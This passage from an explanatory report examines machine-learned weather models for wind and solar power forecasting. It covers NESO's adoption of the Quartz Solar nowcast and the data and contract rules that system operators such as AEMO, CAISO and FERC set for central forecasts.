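Brenna Schjønberg, Parviero and colleagues (2026), in *ML-based time interpolation of AIFS Ensemble for renewable energy forecasting*, call the six-hour step a significant limit on the models' usefulness. They use a second neural network to fill in the hours between AIFS time steps, then feed the result to wind and solar production models and compare it with the physical ensemble. Such a network can infer some of a front's movement from its positions before and after the gap, but it has much less information about fog that forms and clears within the gap.

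Machine-learned models also provide little local detail. AIFS has a grid spacing of about 31 km, compared with about 9 km for the physical ensemble. PVNet uses a 48 km square for each British region. AIFS would have one or two grid points across that square, while the Met Office's model has 24. A version of Aurora uses a finer grid of 0.1 degrees, or roughly 11 km, according to Chantry (2026), but that is still coarser than the Met Office's 2 km.

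Even a better weather forecast would remove only part of the error in a power forecast. In the British wind study, the gap in error between using weather forecasts and using reanalysis, which is close to the actual weather, was 18.5%. Part of that gap came from training on one kind of weather data and forecasting with another. The error outside the gap came from the conversion to power and from how well a grid point represents a particular hill, and a better weather forecast alone would not remove it.

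### Tests on wind and sunshine

Most published tests score the weather and not the megawatts. They also reach different verdicts depending on what counts as the truth.

The least favourable wind result for machine-learned models comes from Kocsis and Baran, who compared AIFS ENS with ECMWF's physical ensemble at 9,246 weather stations around the world. They scored forecasts of 10-metre wind from 13 September to 30 November 2025, and AIFS ENS was worse at every range from 1 to 15 days, by about 4% on CRPS and 3% on MAE. They suggest that its coarser grid partly explains the difference.

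They then corrected both ensembles statistically, using each one's errors over the previous 60 days, and most of the gap disappeared. With the better of two correction methods, the physical ensemble kept a significant lead only for the first four days and at day 15. This is partly good news for electricity forecasters, because a power model trained on a farm's records makes a similar correction. But the physical model still led in the first two days, which matter most to a control room. The test also used the first version of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF has since replaced.

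The learned models look better when scored against analyses. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* reports that AIFS Single beat the IFS on 100-metre wind and solar radiation in the medium range, beyond the first few days. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) converted single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, so that models trained on squared error would not have an advantage. On those scores, GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on 10-metre wind at every range tested. But analyses are smooth, gridded products that these models learned to reproduce. Wind farms respond to the actual wind, so I expect the station results to be a better guide to a single site.

 

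For solar power, the largest reported gain comes from a regional model. *SolarSeer* (2025) forecasts sunshine over the United States for the next 24 hours on a 5 km grid, directly from satellite images. Its RMSE was 27.28% lower than that of HRRR, the main high-resolution American physical model, when both were compared with a reanalysis. The improvement was smaller but still large, at 15.35%, when they were compared with measurements at 1,800 stations.

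AIFS did less well on sunshine in an early test by Solcast (2025), a company that sells solar forecasts. Solcast checked AIFS, the IFS and the American GFS model against its own satellite estimates at most of the world's capitals, for forecasts one, three and five days ahead. pv magazine reports that AIFS had a good average error but a negative bias, and tended to forecast intermediate cloud rather than clear or heavily overcast skies. Training on squared error would produce this pattern. A system operator would then get solar forecasts that were too low on the brightest days, when a surplus is the main worry, and too high on the dullest.

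*Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025) studied Belgium's offshore wind farms using physical weather forecasts and machine-learned power models. It found that better average scores for power did not guarantee better forecasts of ramps, which are sudden rises and falls in output. Similarly, a machine-learned weather model with a better average score may not improve ramp forecasts.

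### Record-breaking weather

Neural networks may fail in weather more extreme than any in their training data. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's findings. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much. HRES did better, and the learned models' errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin.

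Some of that result follows from the choice of cases, because a forecast of the average will always be too moderate on days picked for being extreme. In the example of the front, 9 m/s is the best single forecast for the afternoon, but anyone who checks it only on afternoons when the wind reached 12 m/s will find it 3 m/s too low every time.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested how much the ranking of weather models depends on the scoring method. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora with HRES on weather records set over land in 2022. HRES tended to score better when they counted only the records that happened. The learned models generally scored better when they counted all cases and gave extra weight to extremes. HRES predicted records more often, so it raised more false alarms but missed fewer records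 than the learned models. Scoring only the records that happened leaves out false alarms, while one of the weighted scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

Neither weighting suits a control room, because a missed heat record can leave the grid short of power on the hottest evening of the year, while a false alarm usually means paying for some unneeded reserve. On that view, the learned models' tendency to miss records is the worse fault, even where their overall score is better.

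Machine-learned ensembles can forecast the probability of record heat better than a physical ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's physical ensemble, over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physical ensemble at giving the probability of a heat record, and GenCast was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The physical ensemble's forecasts for London on 19 July 2022, the day Britain first passed 40°C, were all too cool three and a half days ahead.

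A simple statistical correction cut the physical ensemble's misses to 9–16%, as low as those of the learned models, but the learned models still had better overall scores. An electricity forecaster who already corrects the physical ensemble should expect to gain less from switching than the raw comparison suggests.

Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on four learned ensembles and added wind. Two days ahead, all four beat the physical ensemble on heat records, by 18% to 34%. On wind records, three were 16% to 19% better, but a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. The advantage on wind shrank in harder cases. Ten days ahead, for wind far beyond the old record, only one of the four models still beat the physical ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 was about 5% worse.

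About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record-heat threshold, two days ahead, came from cases in which no record fell. It raised fewer false alarms than the physical ensemble, but its forecasts were slightly worse when records did fall. Results also depended on the data used to score the forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored ordinary temperature forecasts against ECMWF's analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four learned models went from better than the physical ensemble to between 43% and 61% worse. WeatherNext 2, which had trained on those analyses, was 31% better.

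Both ensemble studies cover a single year, and the one that includes wind uses grid cells about 165 km across with two values a day, which is too coarse to capture gusts or the peak at one wind farm. There is now fairly strong evidence that learned ensembles can handle record heat, which matters for demand, but much weaker evidence that they can handle the storms that shut down turbines.

### Who uses them

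Power traders were early users. In March 2025 the head of InCommodities, a Danish trading firm, said in Energy Connects' *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded* that AIFS let the firm update its information more often. Traders do most of the balancing in Britain before the control room steps in, so a learned weather model can affect the grid even if no system operator has adopted one.

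The clearest claim that a system operator uses machine-learned weather models comes from a vendor, NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and offers a family of weather models called Earth-2. In an announcement carried by Pipeline, NVIDIA says that Southwest Power Pool, the system operator for much of the central United States, is using two of them, Earth-2 Nowcasting and FourCastNet 3, with the engineering company Hitachi. "Using" could mean anything from a trial to a feed into dispatch. NVIDIA also says that the Chinese energy company GCL is running Earth-2 models in operation for solar forecasts, with better accuracy at lower cost, and that the Italian company Eni is still testing them.

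Santee Cooper, a utility that serves more than 2 million people in South Carolina, announced in September 2026 that it was adopting WeatherNext 2 to forecast demand. Google Cloud (2026), the vendor, reports expected savings of millions of dollars a year and elsewhere gives a target of up to $3 million. Errors in the weather forecast can cost the utility $100,000 an hour, according to Power Magazine, so saving $3 million would mean avoiding about 30 such hours a year. That target seems plausible, but it is not a measured result.

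NESO had not adopted learned weather models by November 2025. Its newer wind and solar forecasts used physical ensembles from the Met Office and ECMWF. NESO's draft strategy mentions AI-based weather prediction only in its plans for 2027 to 2030, as one of the capabilities NESO wants to be ready for.

Some forecast suppliers are also cautious about learned weather models. The German firm emsys forecasts output for about a terawatt of wind and solar capacity. In June 2026 its senior meteorologist said that learned weather models still lacked relevant variables and enough resolution in time and space (Rohwer 2026, *Using AI for Operational Forecast Production*). AIFS now supplies 100-metre wind and solar radiation, so the complaint about variables is partly out of date, but the complaint about resolution still applies to it. At the time, emsys was collecting data and working out how to bring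 the models into its service. Rohwer also cited the finding that physical models do better on record-breaking weather, which the ensemble studies complicated four months later.

The public may learn more about who relies on these models. On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

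## How did Britain's control room come to use a learned solar forecast?

By November 2025 NESO's control room had been using a learned solar forecast for almost three years. Open Climate Fix built the forecast, called Quartz Solar, in the Solar PV Nowcasting project, which ran from 2021 to 2025. There is good evidence that engineers looked at it every day, but published accounts conflict on whether any of NESO's software acts on it.

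### From research to the control room

In August 2021 National Grid ESO (now NESO) announced a project with Open Climate Fix to develop a solar nowcast for the control room (National Grid ESO, 2021). The Network Innovation Allowance, which British network companies can spend on research, funded the project. National Grid ESO had already used machine learning to improve its solar forecasts in work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

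Open Climate Fix spent most of the first phase preparing data. It began full-scale experiments only in November 2021 and reported the results at the end of December. Two of its six models only predicted satellite images. The other four forecast solar output, each with less than half the error of the existing forecast. Krasucka (2022), in *Six Months into the Nowcasting Project Our Results Are Highly Promising*, quotes Lyndon Ruff, then the system operator's lead data scientist, as being "very impressed".

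The developers then had to turn a research model into a tool an engineer could use. Early in 2022 they interviewed Ruff, the modelling specialist Dan Drew, and Alex Carter, an operational manager in the control room. They settled the main features of the first web page in an April workshop with Carter and Ruff, and held a review session in June. Carter alone therefore represented the control room during most of the early design, although Open Climate Fix reported in June that Carter was bringing in more of the team.

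The test version was ready for July 2022. According to Open Climate Fix, it showed the national forecast and the latest estimate of actual output where an engineer could read them without using a mouse, with a map of regional figures below. The developers left out the forecast's uncertainty, though their models calculated it, because they wanted to start with the simplest usable page. They also planned to hide the model's poor night-time forecasts. Control-room users received the first fully operational version in December 2022, according to NESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2023).

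NESO extended the project three times, which added £538,500 to its cost. The national forecast's horizon grew from 8 hours to 36, and by July 2023 users could see a range as well as a single figure. The developers also added a "delta view", which shows how much the latest forecast differs from the one last used, typically four hours earlier. If the strategy team planned for 9 GW of solar at 2 p.m. and the latest forecast is 8.2 GW, the delta view shows the 800 MW shortfall that someone now has to cover.

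According to NESO's close-down report for the project, the control room showed the forecasts on one of its large screens for over two years, and engineers consulted them daily. The service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which allows up to 44 hours of outages a year. Neither the report nor the project's page on the Smarter Networks Portal gives the share of outage time that fell in daylight.

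The forecast could also be available throughout but less accurate on some days, because it would sometimes have to use less frequent satellite images. The European satellite service that supplies images every five minutes goes down for 48 hours every 26 days, and for a whole month each year. Open Climate Fix planned to switch to images taken every 15 minutes during those gaps.

### The accuracy record

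The best-known claim about Quartz Solar is that it is 2.8 times more accurate than the forecast it replaced. That number comes from a test on 2021 data, a year before the control room had the service. In that test, the old forecast had a mean absolute error of 650 MW and the best new model had one of 233 MW.

Open Climate Fix ran this test itself. It trained its models on data from 2020 and had them forecast the next two hours from 1,000 random moments between January and the start of September 2021. It then compared the forecasts with PV_Live's corrected estimates. Assuming that today's output would match yesterday's gave a mean absolute error of 1,136 MW. The old forecast's error was about 43% lower than that, and the best new model's was about 80% lower.

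This was a backtest, in which the models ran on stored data from past days. A backtest can overstate a model's accuracy by including data that would arrive too late in live use. Here the models received satellite images from the half-hour up to the moment of the forecast. In June 2022, Open Climate Fix put the delay in live images at between half an hour and an hour in one report, and at about 15 minutes, or an hour at worst, in another. With either delay, the live service had to use older images than the test did.

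The MAE of 190 MW comes from a second backtest on 2021 data, in which an experimental model called Power Perceiver again forecast two hours ahead. Open Climate Fix tested this model at many more times than the earlier models, because its performance varied a lot with the time chosen. The errors of 233 and 190 MW are therefore not strictly comparable.

In 2022 the live service ran PVNet, which the developers had not yet scored, so neither figure describes the forecasts the control room saw. The 233 MW is the error of a different model, OptiFlow. The developers expected PVNet to do about as well as an earlier network of the same type, which had an MAE of 276 MW, less than half that of the old forecast. Power Perceiver was due to go live later in 2022, but the final service did not include it. This may be because large models are difficult to run in live service, which NESO lists among the project's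 lessons.

Later results compare the project's forecasts with those from NESO's Platform for Energy Forecasting (PEF), the software that produces its own forecasts:

| Result | How far ahead | Kind of test | Who calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of 233 MW, against 650 MW for the old forecast | Up to 2 hours | Backtest, January to August 2021 | Open Climate Fix |
| MAE of 190 MW, against 650 MW for the old forecast | Up to 2 hours | Backtest on 2021 data, at more moments | Open Climate Fix |
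| Errors 38% lower than PEF's | Not given | Not given | Not given; published by NESO |
| Forecasts over 40% more accurate than PEF's, after upgrades | Up to 8 hours | Not given | Not given; published by NESO |
| Errors of 1 GW on 5% of days, against 23% with PEF | Not given | Not given | Not given; published by NESO |

A 40% lower error makes a forecast about 1.7 times as accurate, not 2.8 times. The longer horizon probably explains some of the difference, because satellite images help most in the first few hours. Even so, Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) applies the 2.8 figure to within-day forecasts generally, without mentioning the two-hour limit or the date of the test.

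The figures on large misses probably matter more to a dispatcher. By NESO's figures, a forecast error of 1 GW would occur on about 84 days a year with PEF and about 18 with Quartz. That is a big improvement if the comparison is fair, but NESO does not give the period covered or the forecast horizon. If the PEF forecasts were made the day before and the Quartz forecasts two hours before, much of the gap would arise because the Quartz forecasts were made later. NESO also does not say whether a single bad half-hour is enough for a day to count. It describes the errors as "recorded", which suggests but does not confirm that the forecasts were live.

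The November 2025 announcements give another figure. Open Climate Fix claims to have halved large errors, but a fall from 23% of days to 5% is a cut of nearly four-fifths. pv magazine reports that the tool halved forecasting errors in general. These may be three separate measurements or loose versions of the same one.

NESO published the close-down report, but parts of it use "we" for Open Climate Fix, so the developer may have calculated the later figures too. The comparison is also old. NESO's *PV Nowcasting*, which reports the 40% gain, still calls the company NG-ESO, so it was probably written before the name changed in October 2024. In 2025 NESO introduced its own new solar model, which it says outperforms the old ones. The comparison that matters now is between that model and Quartz, but NESO does not appear to have published one.

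### How far does the control room rely on it?

PEF produces NESO's forecasts of wind, solar, national demand and demand at each grid supply point, and supplies them to control-room staff, other NESO systems and the electricity market. A version already existed in 2021. NESO launched a rebuilt version on a new cloud service in September 2024 and has been moving its forecasts across since then. NESO maintains the new platform itself, whereas outside companies maintained the older forecasting software.

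In June 2022 Open Climate Fix described two ways the control room could use its forecast. Engineers could read it on a web page, which required only a login. NESO's software could also collect it directly through an API, a connection between programs, but NESO would have to work out how its systems would use the data. Open Climate Fix did not expect the direct connection in 2022, and it listed its dependence on other NESO projects as a risk.

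The later statements do not make it plain how far the direct connection got:

| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NESO, slides for a forecasting meeting | "Integrate Solar Nowcasting" was completed between April and June 2025 |
| November 2025 | Open Climate Fix, announcement | Quartz is fully integrated, "from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control" |
| November 2025 | NESO, draft strategy | Third-party forecasts are "used only for reference" and feed no control-centre systems or published forecasts |
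| November 2025 | NESO, the same draft | The project's solar forecasts are "available operationally in PEF" |
| January 2026 | NESO, close-down report | Engineers consulted the forecasts daily on a large screen |

NESO may not count Quartz as a third-party forecast, and if it doesn't, its two statements in the draft don't conflict. NESO paid for Quartz's development, and the draft lists the project among NESO's own innovation work. The draft mentions outside vendors separately, as something for NESO to try the following year. If "third-party" means only those vendors, Quartz could feed control-centre systems without contradicting the draft.

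But every statement could also be true if only people use the Quartz forecast. PEF could hold the forecast and make it available to staff while the scheduling software used another one. If engineers look at the forecast before each decision on reserve, it would be fair to call it integrated into operations, although "real-time control" would be a generous description of showing it on a screen.

NESO's publications about its other solar forecast make this second explanation more likely. Since May 2025, PEF has supplied NESO's wider systems with solar forecasts that NESO describes as in-house and that began as a copy of the method in its older software. The newer in-house forecasts use weather ensembles, which the live Quartz service does not, so the control centre had at least two distinct solar forecasts. In October 2025 NESO was feeding its own new solar model's output into its demand forecasting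 tools. It could have blended in Quartz as well, but it does not describe doing so.

Some evidence suggests that NESO's live demand forecast does use Quartz. NESO's October slides list the integration of solar nowcasting as one of the steps to improve its day-ahead demand forecast, which probably means more than displaying a web page on a wall. The close-down report also mentions an 8% fall in demand forecast error when NESO's model used Quartz. But in 2023 NESO had planned to try the combination in a test environment, and an improvement there would not show that the live forecast uses Quartz.

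The statements also came from different teams. NESO's energy forecasting team produced the draft strategy, while the November announcement quotes Carolina Tortora, NESO's head of AI, digitalisation and innovation. A forecasting team would probably use "feed" to mean a data connection, while an innovation team has good reason to describe a project it has brought into daily use as integrated.

NESO published its final strategy in March 2026 and a summary of the changes since the draft in June. The summary lists clarifications, a commitment to annual reviews and a delivery plan, and does not mention outside forecasts. Open Climate Fix's web page *Technology to accelerate the energy transition* describes Quartz as "used daily" by NESO, which would be true on either account.

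The evidence suggests that people at NESO use Quartz regularly, probably including when they decide how much reserve to hold. It does not establish that Quartz sets NESO's official solar forecast or feeds directly into the software that schedules power stations. The distinction affects traders as well as engineers. In comments NESO collected on its strategy, one participant argued that NESO must publish any third-party forecasts it bases decisions on, so that nobody trades on inside knowledge. Anyone can get access to the Quartz API, and eight energy traders and smart-home companies were using the forecast by January 2026, but outsiders still cannot tell how much weight NESO gives it.

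### What built trust and what slowed it

NESO knows much more about the forecast's accuracy than about whether engineers trusted it. The original plan made user satisfaction a test of success and proposed exploring ways to measure how people used the system. The close-down report gives no figures for either, and "consulted daily" could mean that a dispatcher changed plans because of the forecast or only glanced at it. The lessons the project lists are therefore mostly its developers' judgements.

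They attribute some of the success to the interface. Open Climate Fix brought in a specialist designer, and NESO says that later work with control-room engineers confirmed the value of this. Speed must have mattered too. Some queries originally took 20 seconds, a long wait for someone managing the grid's frequency, and the developers cut this to less than one second.

Checking the data took more effort than the team expected. Before training the early models, specialists plotted data from different sources together to see whether they agreed. On maps of the area around London for 15 October 2020, for example, solar output fell as cloud developed. If the satellite clock had been an hour out, the two would not have lined up. Automatic tests checked for missing and impossible values. NESO concludes that clear, simple checks build trust in the data.

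Some problems still appeared after the service was running. Small parts of the code broke in a leap year. PV_Live changed its regional boundaries, and the developers had to update their data to match. They also found that PV_Live's national estimate does not equal the sum of its regional estimates, so an engineer adding up the regions on the map could get a different total from the national figure. This mismatch was one reason they built a separate national model.

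Quartz's open code may also have helped. Another participant in NESO's consultation considered outside vendors less urgent than in-house forecasting, which they thought was more explainable, useful and open. Quartz is an outside forecast, but NESO's data scientists can read its code and could run it themselves. Access to the code helps only if NESO has staff with time to read it, and it does not make a neural network's individual forecasts easy to explain.

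The project reports "particularly high turnover" in NESO's forecasting team, which made communication difficult until the later stages. A dispatcher could use the web page without help from that team, but connecting the forecast to NESO's systems required people who understood both. The turnover may partly explain why NESO did not mark the integration complete until mid-2025, although the display had reached the control room in December 2022. NESO was also rebuilding PEF during that time, which could have caused much of the delay on its own.

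## What does a system operator need before it can run a central forecast?

A central forecast is one that the system operator makes or buys for every wind and solar farm on its grid. The forecaster needs to know where each farm is, what equipment it has, how much power it is generating now and which parts are out of service. Most of that information belongs to the farms' owners, so system operators and regulators have written rules that require owners to supply it.

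### Why not add up the farms' own forecasts?

A system operator could instead ask each farm for a forecast and add them up. These forecasts would be made at different times from different weather data, and some would be missing. Owners may also have commercial reasons to bias their forecasts. If 100 farms each forecast 3 MW too little to avoid a penalty for falling short, the control room will plan for 300 MW less than it gets. A central forecaster treats all farms alike, and can use a sudden drop in output at one farm as a warning for those downwind.

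There is also a reasonable case for having wind and solar farms forecast their own output. A farm's staff know first when a turbine has failed, or that they will shut down if the price turns negative. A single central model can also be wrong everywhere at once, while the errors of many independent forecasters partly cancel. In Australia, farms' own five-minute forecasts have had smaller errors than AEMO's central ones, and AEMO encourages owners to submit them.

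The main American rule is *Integration of Variable Energy Resources* (2012), known as Order 764, issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. It required wind and solar farms to supply data where the transmission company chooses to forecast, but it did not require anyone to forecast centrally. FERC cited an estimate that forecasting wind and solar output could cut operating costs in the western United States by up to 14%, or $5 billion a year. This supports forecasting but doesn't show that a central forecast is better than the sum of the farms' own forecasts.

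### What each farm has to send

AEMO's *NEM Operational Forecasting and Dispatch Handbook for wind and solar generators* (2023) gives an unusually full list of what an operator needs. Before registering, each large farm submits an energy conversion model, which describes how the farm turns wind or sunlight into electrical output. AEMO takes two to six weeks to approve the model, then enters it into AWEFS, its forecasting system for wind, or ASEFS, its system for solar. An error in the model affects every forecast that uses it. For example, if an owner lists 50 turbines but builds only 45, a forecast based on the list will be 11% too high at any wind speed.

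Once the farm is running, it sends live signals:

| Signal | Use in the forecast | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Power output | Starting point for the next five minutes | The forecast can't correct its latest error |
| Control set-point | Shows whether the farm is holding back | Deliberately reduced output looks like weak wind or sun |
| Local limit | Caps the forecast at what the farm can export | The forecast includes power that can't reach the grid |
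| Turbines or inverters available | Scales the forecast to working equipment | Broken equipment counts as working |
| Wind speed, or sunlight on the panels | Estimates available power while the farm is holding back | Nothing shows how much the farm could produce |
| Turbines shut down by extreme wind | Removes them from the estimate | A storm shutdown looks like high output |

AWEFS and ASEFS normally base the five-minute forecast on the farm's current output. When the farm has been instructed to produce less than it could, they use the weather signals instead.

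A new farm starts on a simpler forecast that uses a power curve and some of the same signals. If any of those signals is bad, the software uses persistence, which repeats the farm's current output as the forecast. Suppose the wind would allow 100 MW, but grid congestion limits the farm to 60 MW and it produces 58 MW to stay below the limit. The next forecast is 58 MW. If the limit continues, the farm must stay at or below the new target, so it produces 56 MW, and the forecast falls again. AEMO warns that a farm's forecast and targets can shrink to zero this way, even though the wind has not dropped.

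Instruments can also cause forecast errors when they are working properly. When a solar farm locks its panels in one position because of high wind, its sunlight signal has to match that position. If the sensor keeps following the sun, the forecast will probably be too high. Wind instruments mounted on a turbine don't measure the true wind, according to CAISO's *Market Operations BPM Appendices* (2026), but a model can still learn how their readings relate to that turbine's output. Separate weather masts avoid the problem at extra cost, and the Irish system operator, EirGrid, has studied laser-based wind measurement as an alternative.

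Owners also have to report outages. From the output reading alone, an operator can't tell whether a farm's output has dropped by 10 MW because the wind has eased, in which case it may recover within the hour, or because a transformer has failed, in which case the loss will last until someone repairs it. FERC first proposed that farms report any unplanned loss of 1 MW or more lasting 15 minutes. CAISO already used the 1 MW threshold. The American wind industry's association wanted farms to report only outages above 10% of their capacity, which would have let a 29 MW outage at a 300 MW farm go unreported. FERC left each farm and its transmission company to negotiate the threshold.

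### Keeping curtailed hours out of the training data

Curtailment means holding a farm's output below what the weather allows, because the grid is congested or the price is too low. Suppose a farm's records contain ten hours with wind of 11 m/s. In six of them it ran freely and produced 80 MW, and in the other four the system operator limited it to 30 MW. A model that minimises squared error and sees only wind and output will learn the average:

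(6 × 80 + 4 × 30) ÷ 10 = 60 MW

That forecast is wrong in all ten hours. It is 20 MW too low when the farm runs freely and 30 MW too high when it is curtailed. If the developer removes the four curtailed hours, the model learns the correct 80 MW, and the control room can apply any limit afterwards. With the uncorrected model, 50 such farms would together produce 1,000 MW more than forecast on a windy day without congestion.

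The developer can remove curtailed hours only if the records identify them. *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 2* (Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner, 2019) advises supplying curtailed data with a flag or with a record of what the plant could have produced. The record of potential output is more useful where curtailment is common. Congestion tends to occur in strong wind, so deleting every curtailed hour may leave the model with few examples of the windiest weather.

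AEMO also separates the weather from the owner's commercial choices in daily use. Its central forecast estimates how much a farm could generate, and the owner's bid sets the most the owner is willing to generate. The dispatch software uses the lower figure. If the forecast is 80 MW and the owner offers 50 MW, the software plans on 50 MW.

System operators differ in how much history they require before forecasting a new farm's output. CAISO needs at least 30 consecutive days of good data to train its models. AEMO can start building a model after two days and retunes it weeks or months later, once it has enough uncurtailed data. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend 12 months or more where the seasons differ, though they say most suppliers can train a model reasonably well on three to six months. If a model is trained on 30 days of July data, its training data include no winter weather at that site,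 so a farm's first winter forecasts deserve extra caution.

### Timing, warnings and ranges

The forecast has to arrive as often as the control room makes decisions. CAISO's outside supplier provides a forecast for the next seven hours in five-minute steps and updates it every five minutes. Möhrlen and colleagues list hour-ahead forecasts that receive new data only once a day among their examples of bad design. Such a forecast can't respond to an error that began the same morning. *Task 3.3 Data Requirements*, from the International Energy Agency's wind research programme (IEA Wind), describes combining the forecast trend with live site measurements as the best current method for forecasting the next few hours and high-wind shutdowns.

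Even with good live data, a central forecast can miss a sudden loss of output. In 2023, the AWEFS forecasts used in AEMO's plans for the hours and days ahead generally missed high-wind shutdowns, because they used average wind speeds over long time steps. Missed shutdowns in South Australia made reserves differ by about 800 MW from the forecast made four hours earlier, and by 600 MW from the one made half an hour earlier. AWEFS also left out the effect of extreme heat, which makes some turbines reduce output or stop. This omission caused an error of about 450 MW in Victoria.

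AEMO relies on owners to fill this gap by watching local forecasts and lowering their stated limits in time. AEMO's study of 20 December 2019 found that temperature forecasts three days ahead had given owners in Victoria enough warning to do this. But the arrangement depends on dozens of companies acting correctly on the hottest and stormiest days, when the grid may have little spare capacity.

Ice on turbine blades can also cut output while the wind stays strong, so a model that uses only wind speed will forecast too much power. FERC requires wind farms to provide at least temperature, wind speed, wind direction and air pressure data. It does not require humidity data, although icing needs moisture as well as cold. A transmission company in an icy region would have to negotiate for more data or rely on a weather forecast.

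A central forecast must also include ranges. Möhrlen and Zack (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions, Part 1*, argue that an operator cannot determine how much reserve to hold from a single-figure forecast. AEMO uses the middle forecast for dispatch, but for some reserve assessments it uses a lower figure that output should exceed nine times in ten.

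### When data or forecasts stop arriving

An interruption is dangerous mainly when nobody notices it. If a new demand forecast fails to arrive, CAISO's market software keeps using the old one and alerts staff after 30 minutes. By then it may have run six five-minute dispatches on the old forecast. CAISO's supplier forecasts every wind and solar farm, including those that submit their own forecasts, so CAISO has a replacement if a farm's forecast goes missing.

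If a farm's live limit signal fails, its owner can lower the maximum in the farm's bid. If that is impossible, the owner can ask AEMO's control room to impose a limit by hand. AEMO therefore requires farms to have staff it can reach at any hour.

Möhrlen and Zack recommend duplicating not only the computers that deliver the forecast but also its inputs and methods, which they say users often neglect. Two suppliers with separate servers but the same weather model will both be wrong when that model misplaces a storm. Contracts also need penalties for slow repairs. Without them, a supplier can ignore a requirement such as full recovery within two hours and offer a lower price.

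### Who supplies the data and who pays

| | Who must send data | What owners pay | If the data are poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC Order 764 | New wind and solar farms above 20 MW, where the transmission company forecasts | Any extra instruments needed | FERC can settle disputes over what the farm must send |
| CAISO | Wind and solar farms in its market | Instruments, and usually $0.10 per megawatt-hour generated | Written notice, then loss of the special market treatment for wind and solar |
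| AEMO | Large wind and solar farms, and some others | Monitoring equipment | A less accurate forecast and possibly higher charges for frequency control |

CAISO sets its fee to recover the cost of forecasting. A 100 MW farm that produces 30% of its maximum over a year generates about 263,000 megawatt-hours, so it pays about $26,000. The fee is small compared with the value of the electricity, and it gives CAISO a budget that grows with the amount of wind and solar power it has to forecast.

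AEMO's charges give owners a more gradual incentive than CAISO's sanction. Under the rules in the 2023 handbook, bad signals could widen the gap between a farm's target and its output, and so raise the farm's share of the cost of frequency control. At CAISO, an owner who ignores the written notice loses the treatment that lets the farm's schedule follow its forecast. This is a strong threat, but it gives owners whose data are already adequate little reason to improve them.

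FERC applied the American order only to new connections, although one wind company, NaturEner, argued that missing data from existing farms would make forecasts less reliable and force system operators to hold more reserve. FERC also left much of the detail to negotiation. When NextEra and Invenergy, which own wind farms, objected that transmission companies might demand several weather masts when one was enough, FERC told the parties to settle this case by case. For solar farms, it replaced "cloud cover" in the requirements with irradiance, the strength of the sunlight, because "cloud cover" was imprecise. ERCOT sets its own data rules, since most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's authority over transmission rates.

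In Britain, the system operator, NESO, has more of the responsibility. It has historically bought weather data and made the energy forecasts itself, which it calls unusual. Many other system operators buy several commercial forecasts, and some contract out all of their forecasting. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, tracks NESO's day-ahead forecast errors for national demand and wind against the average of the previous five years.

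### Choosing a forecast supplier and holding it to account

A system operator that buys forecasts has little guidance for comparing suppliers. The industry has no standards for designing or evaluating forecasts, according to IEA Wind (2024). The nearest substitute is IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection*, first published in 2019 and revised in 2022. In October 2023, a committee of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, agreed to develop a formal standard.

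An operator can choose a supplier by running a trial in which several suppliers forecast the same farms. In their 2019 guidance, Möhrlen and Zack prefer to examine suppliers' methods and put a performance incentive in the contract if the farms total less than 100 MW, or more than 1,000 MW spread over a large area. For the smaller group, a trial can cost more than a year of forecasts and delay the service by up to a year. For the larger group, testing every farm is expensive, and testing only a few may not show which supplier would do best overall.

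People who worked for forecasting companies edited that guidance, and such companies may prefer bonuses to unpaid trials. The guidance's cost argument still seems sound for a small owner, but it is weaker for a national system operator, whose forecast errors can cost far more than a trial.

A trial also has to prevent cheating, which Möhrlen and colleagues treat as a routine problem. Suppose two suppliers are each off by 100 MW on nine days and by 900 MW on a stormy tenth, for an average error of 180 MW. If one of them sends no forecast for the storm, its average falls to 100 MW and it appears to win. The organiser should therefore score suppliers only on periods for which all of them sent a forecast. It should also collect each forecast before the period it covers begins, so that no supplier can replace it with a better one later.

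Dropping the storm from the scores makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the day that matters most to a control room. A system operator should count missed deliveries separately and penalise them. Because a one-month trial in a calm month would reveal very little about storms, the trial should also include the weather that causes the operator most trouble, even if that means testing on past data.

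The amount of training data can also decide which method wins the trial. Machine-learning methods gain more from long records than simpler methods do. If the organiser supplies three years of data but most of the farms in the real service have only six months, the trial may favour a method that will do worse in use.

Once the operator has chosen a supplier, Möhrlen and Zack suggest tying part of its pay to forecast performance, typically 10–30% of the yearly contract. They prefer a sliding scale to a single pass mark. On a $200,000 contract with a 20% bonus, the bonus might rise from zero at an average error of 5% of capacity to $40,000 at 4%. A supplier that reached 4.4% would earn $24,000 and still have a reason to improve. With a pass mark of 4%, it would earn no bonus and might stop trying.

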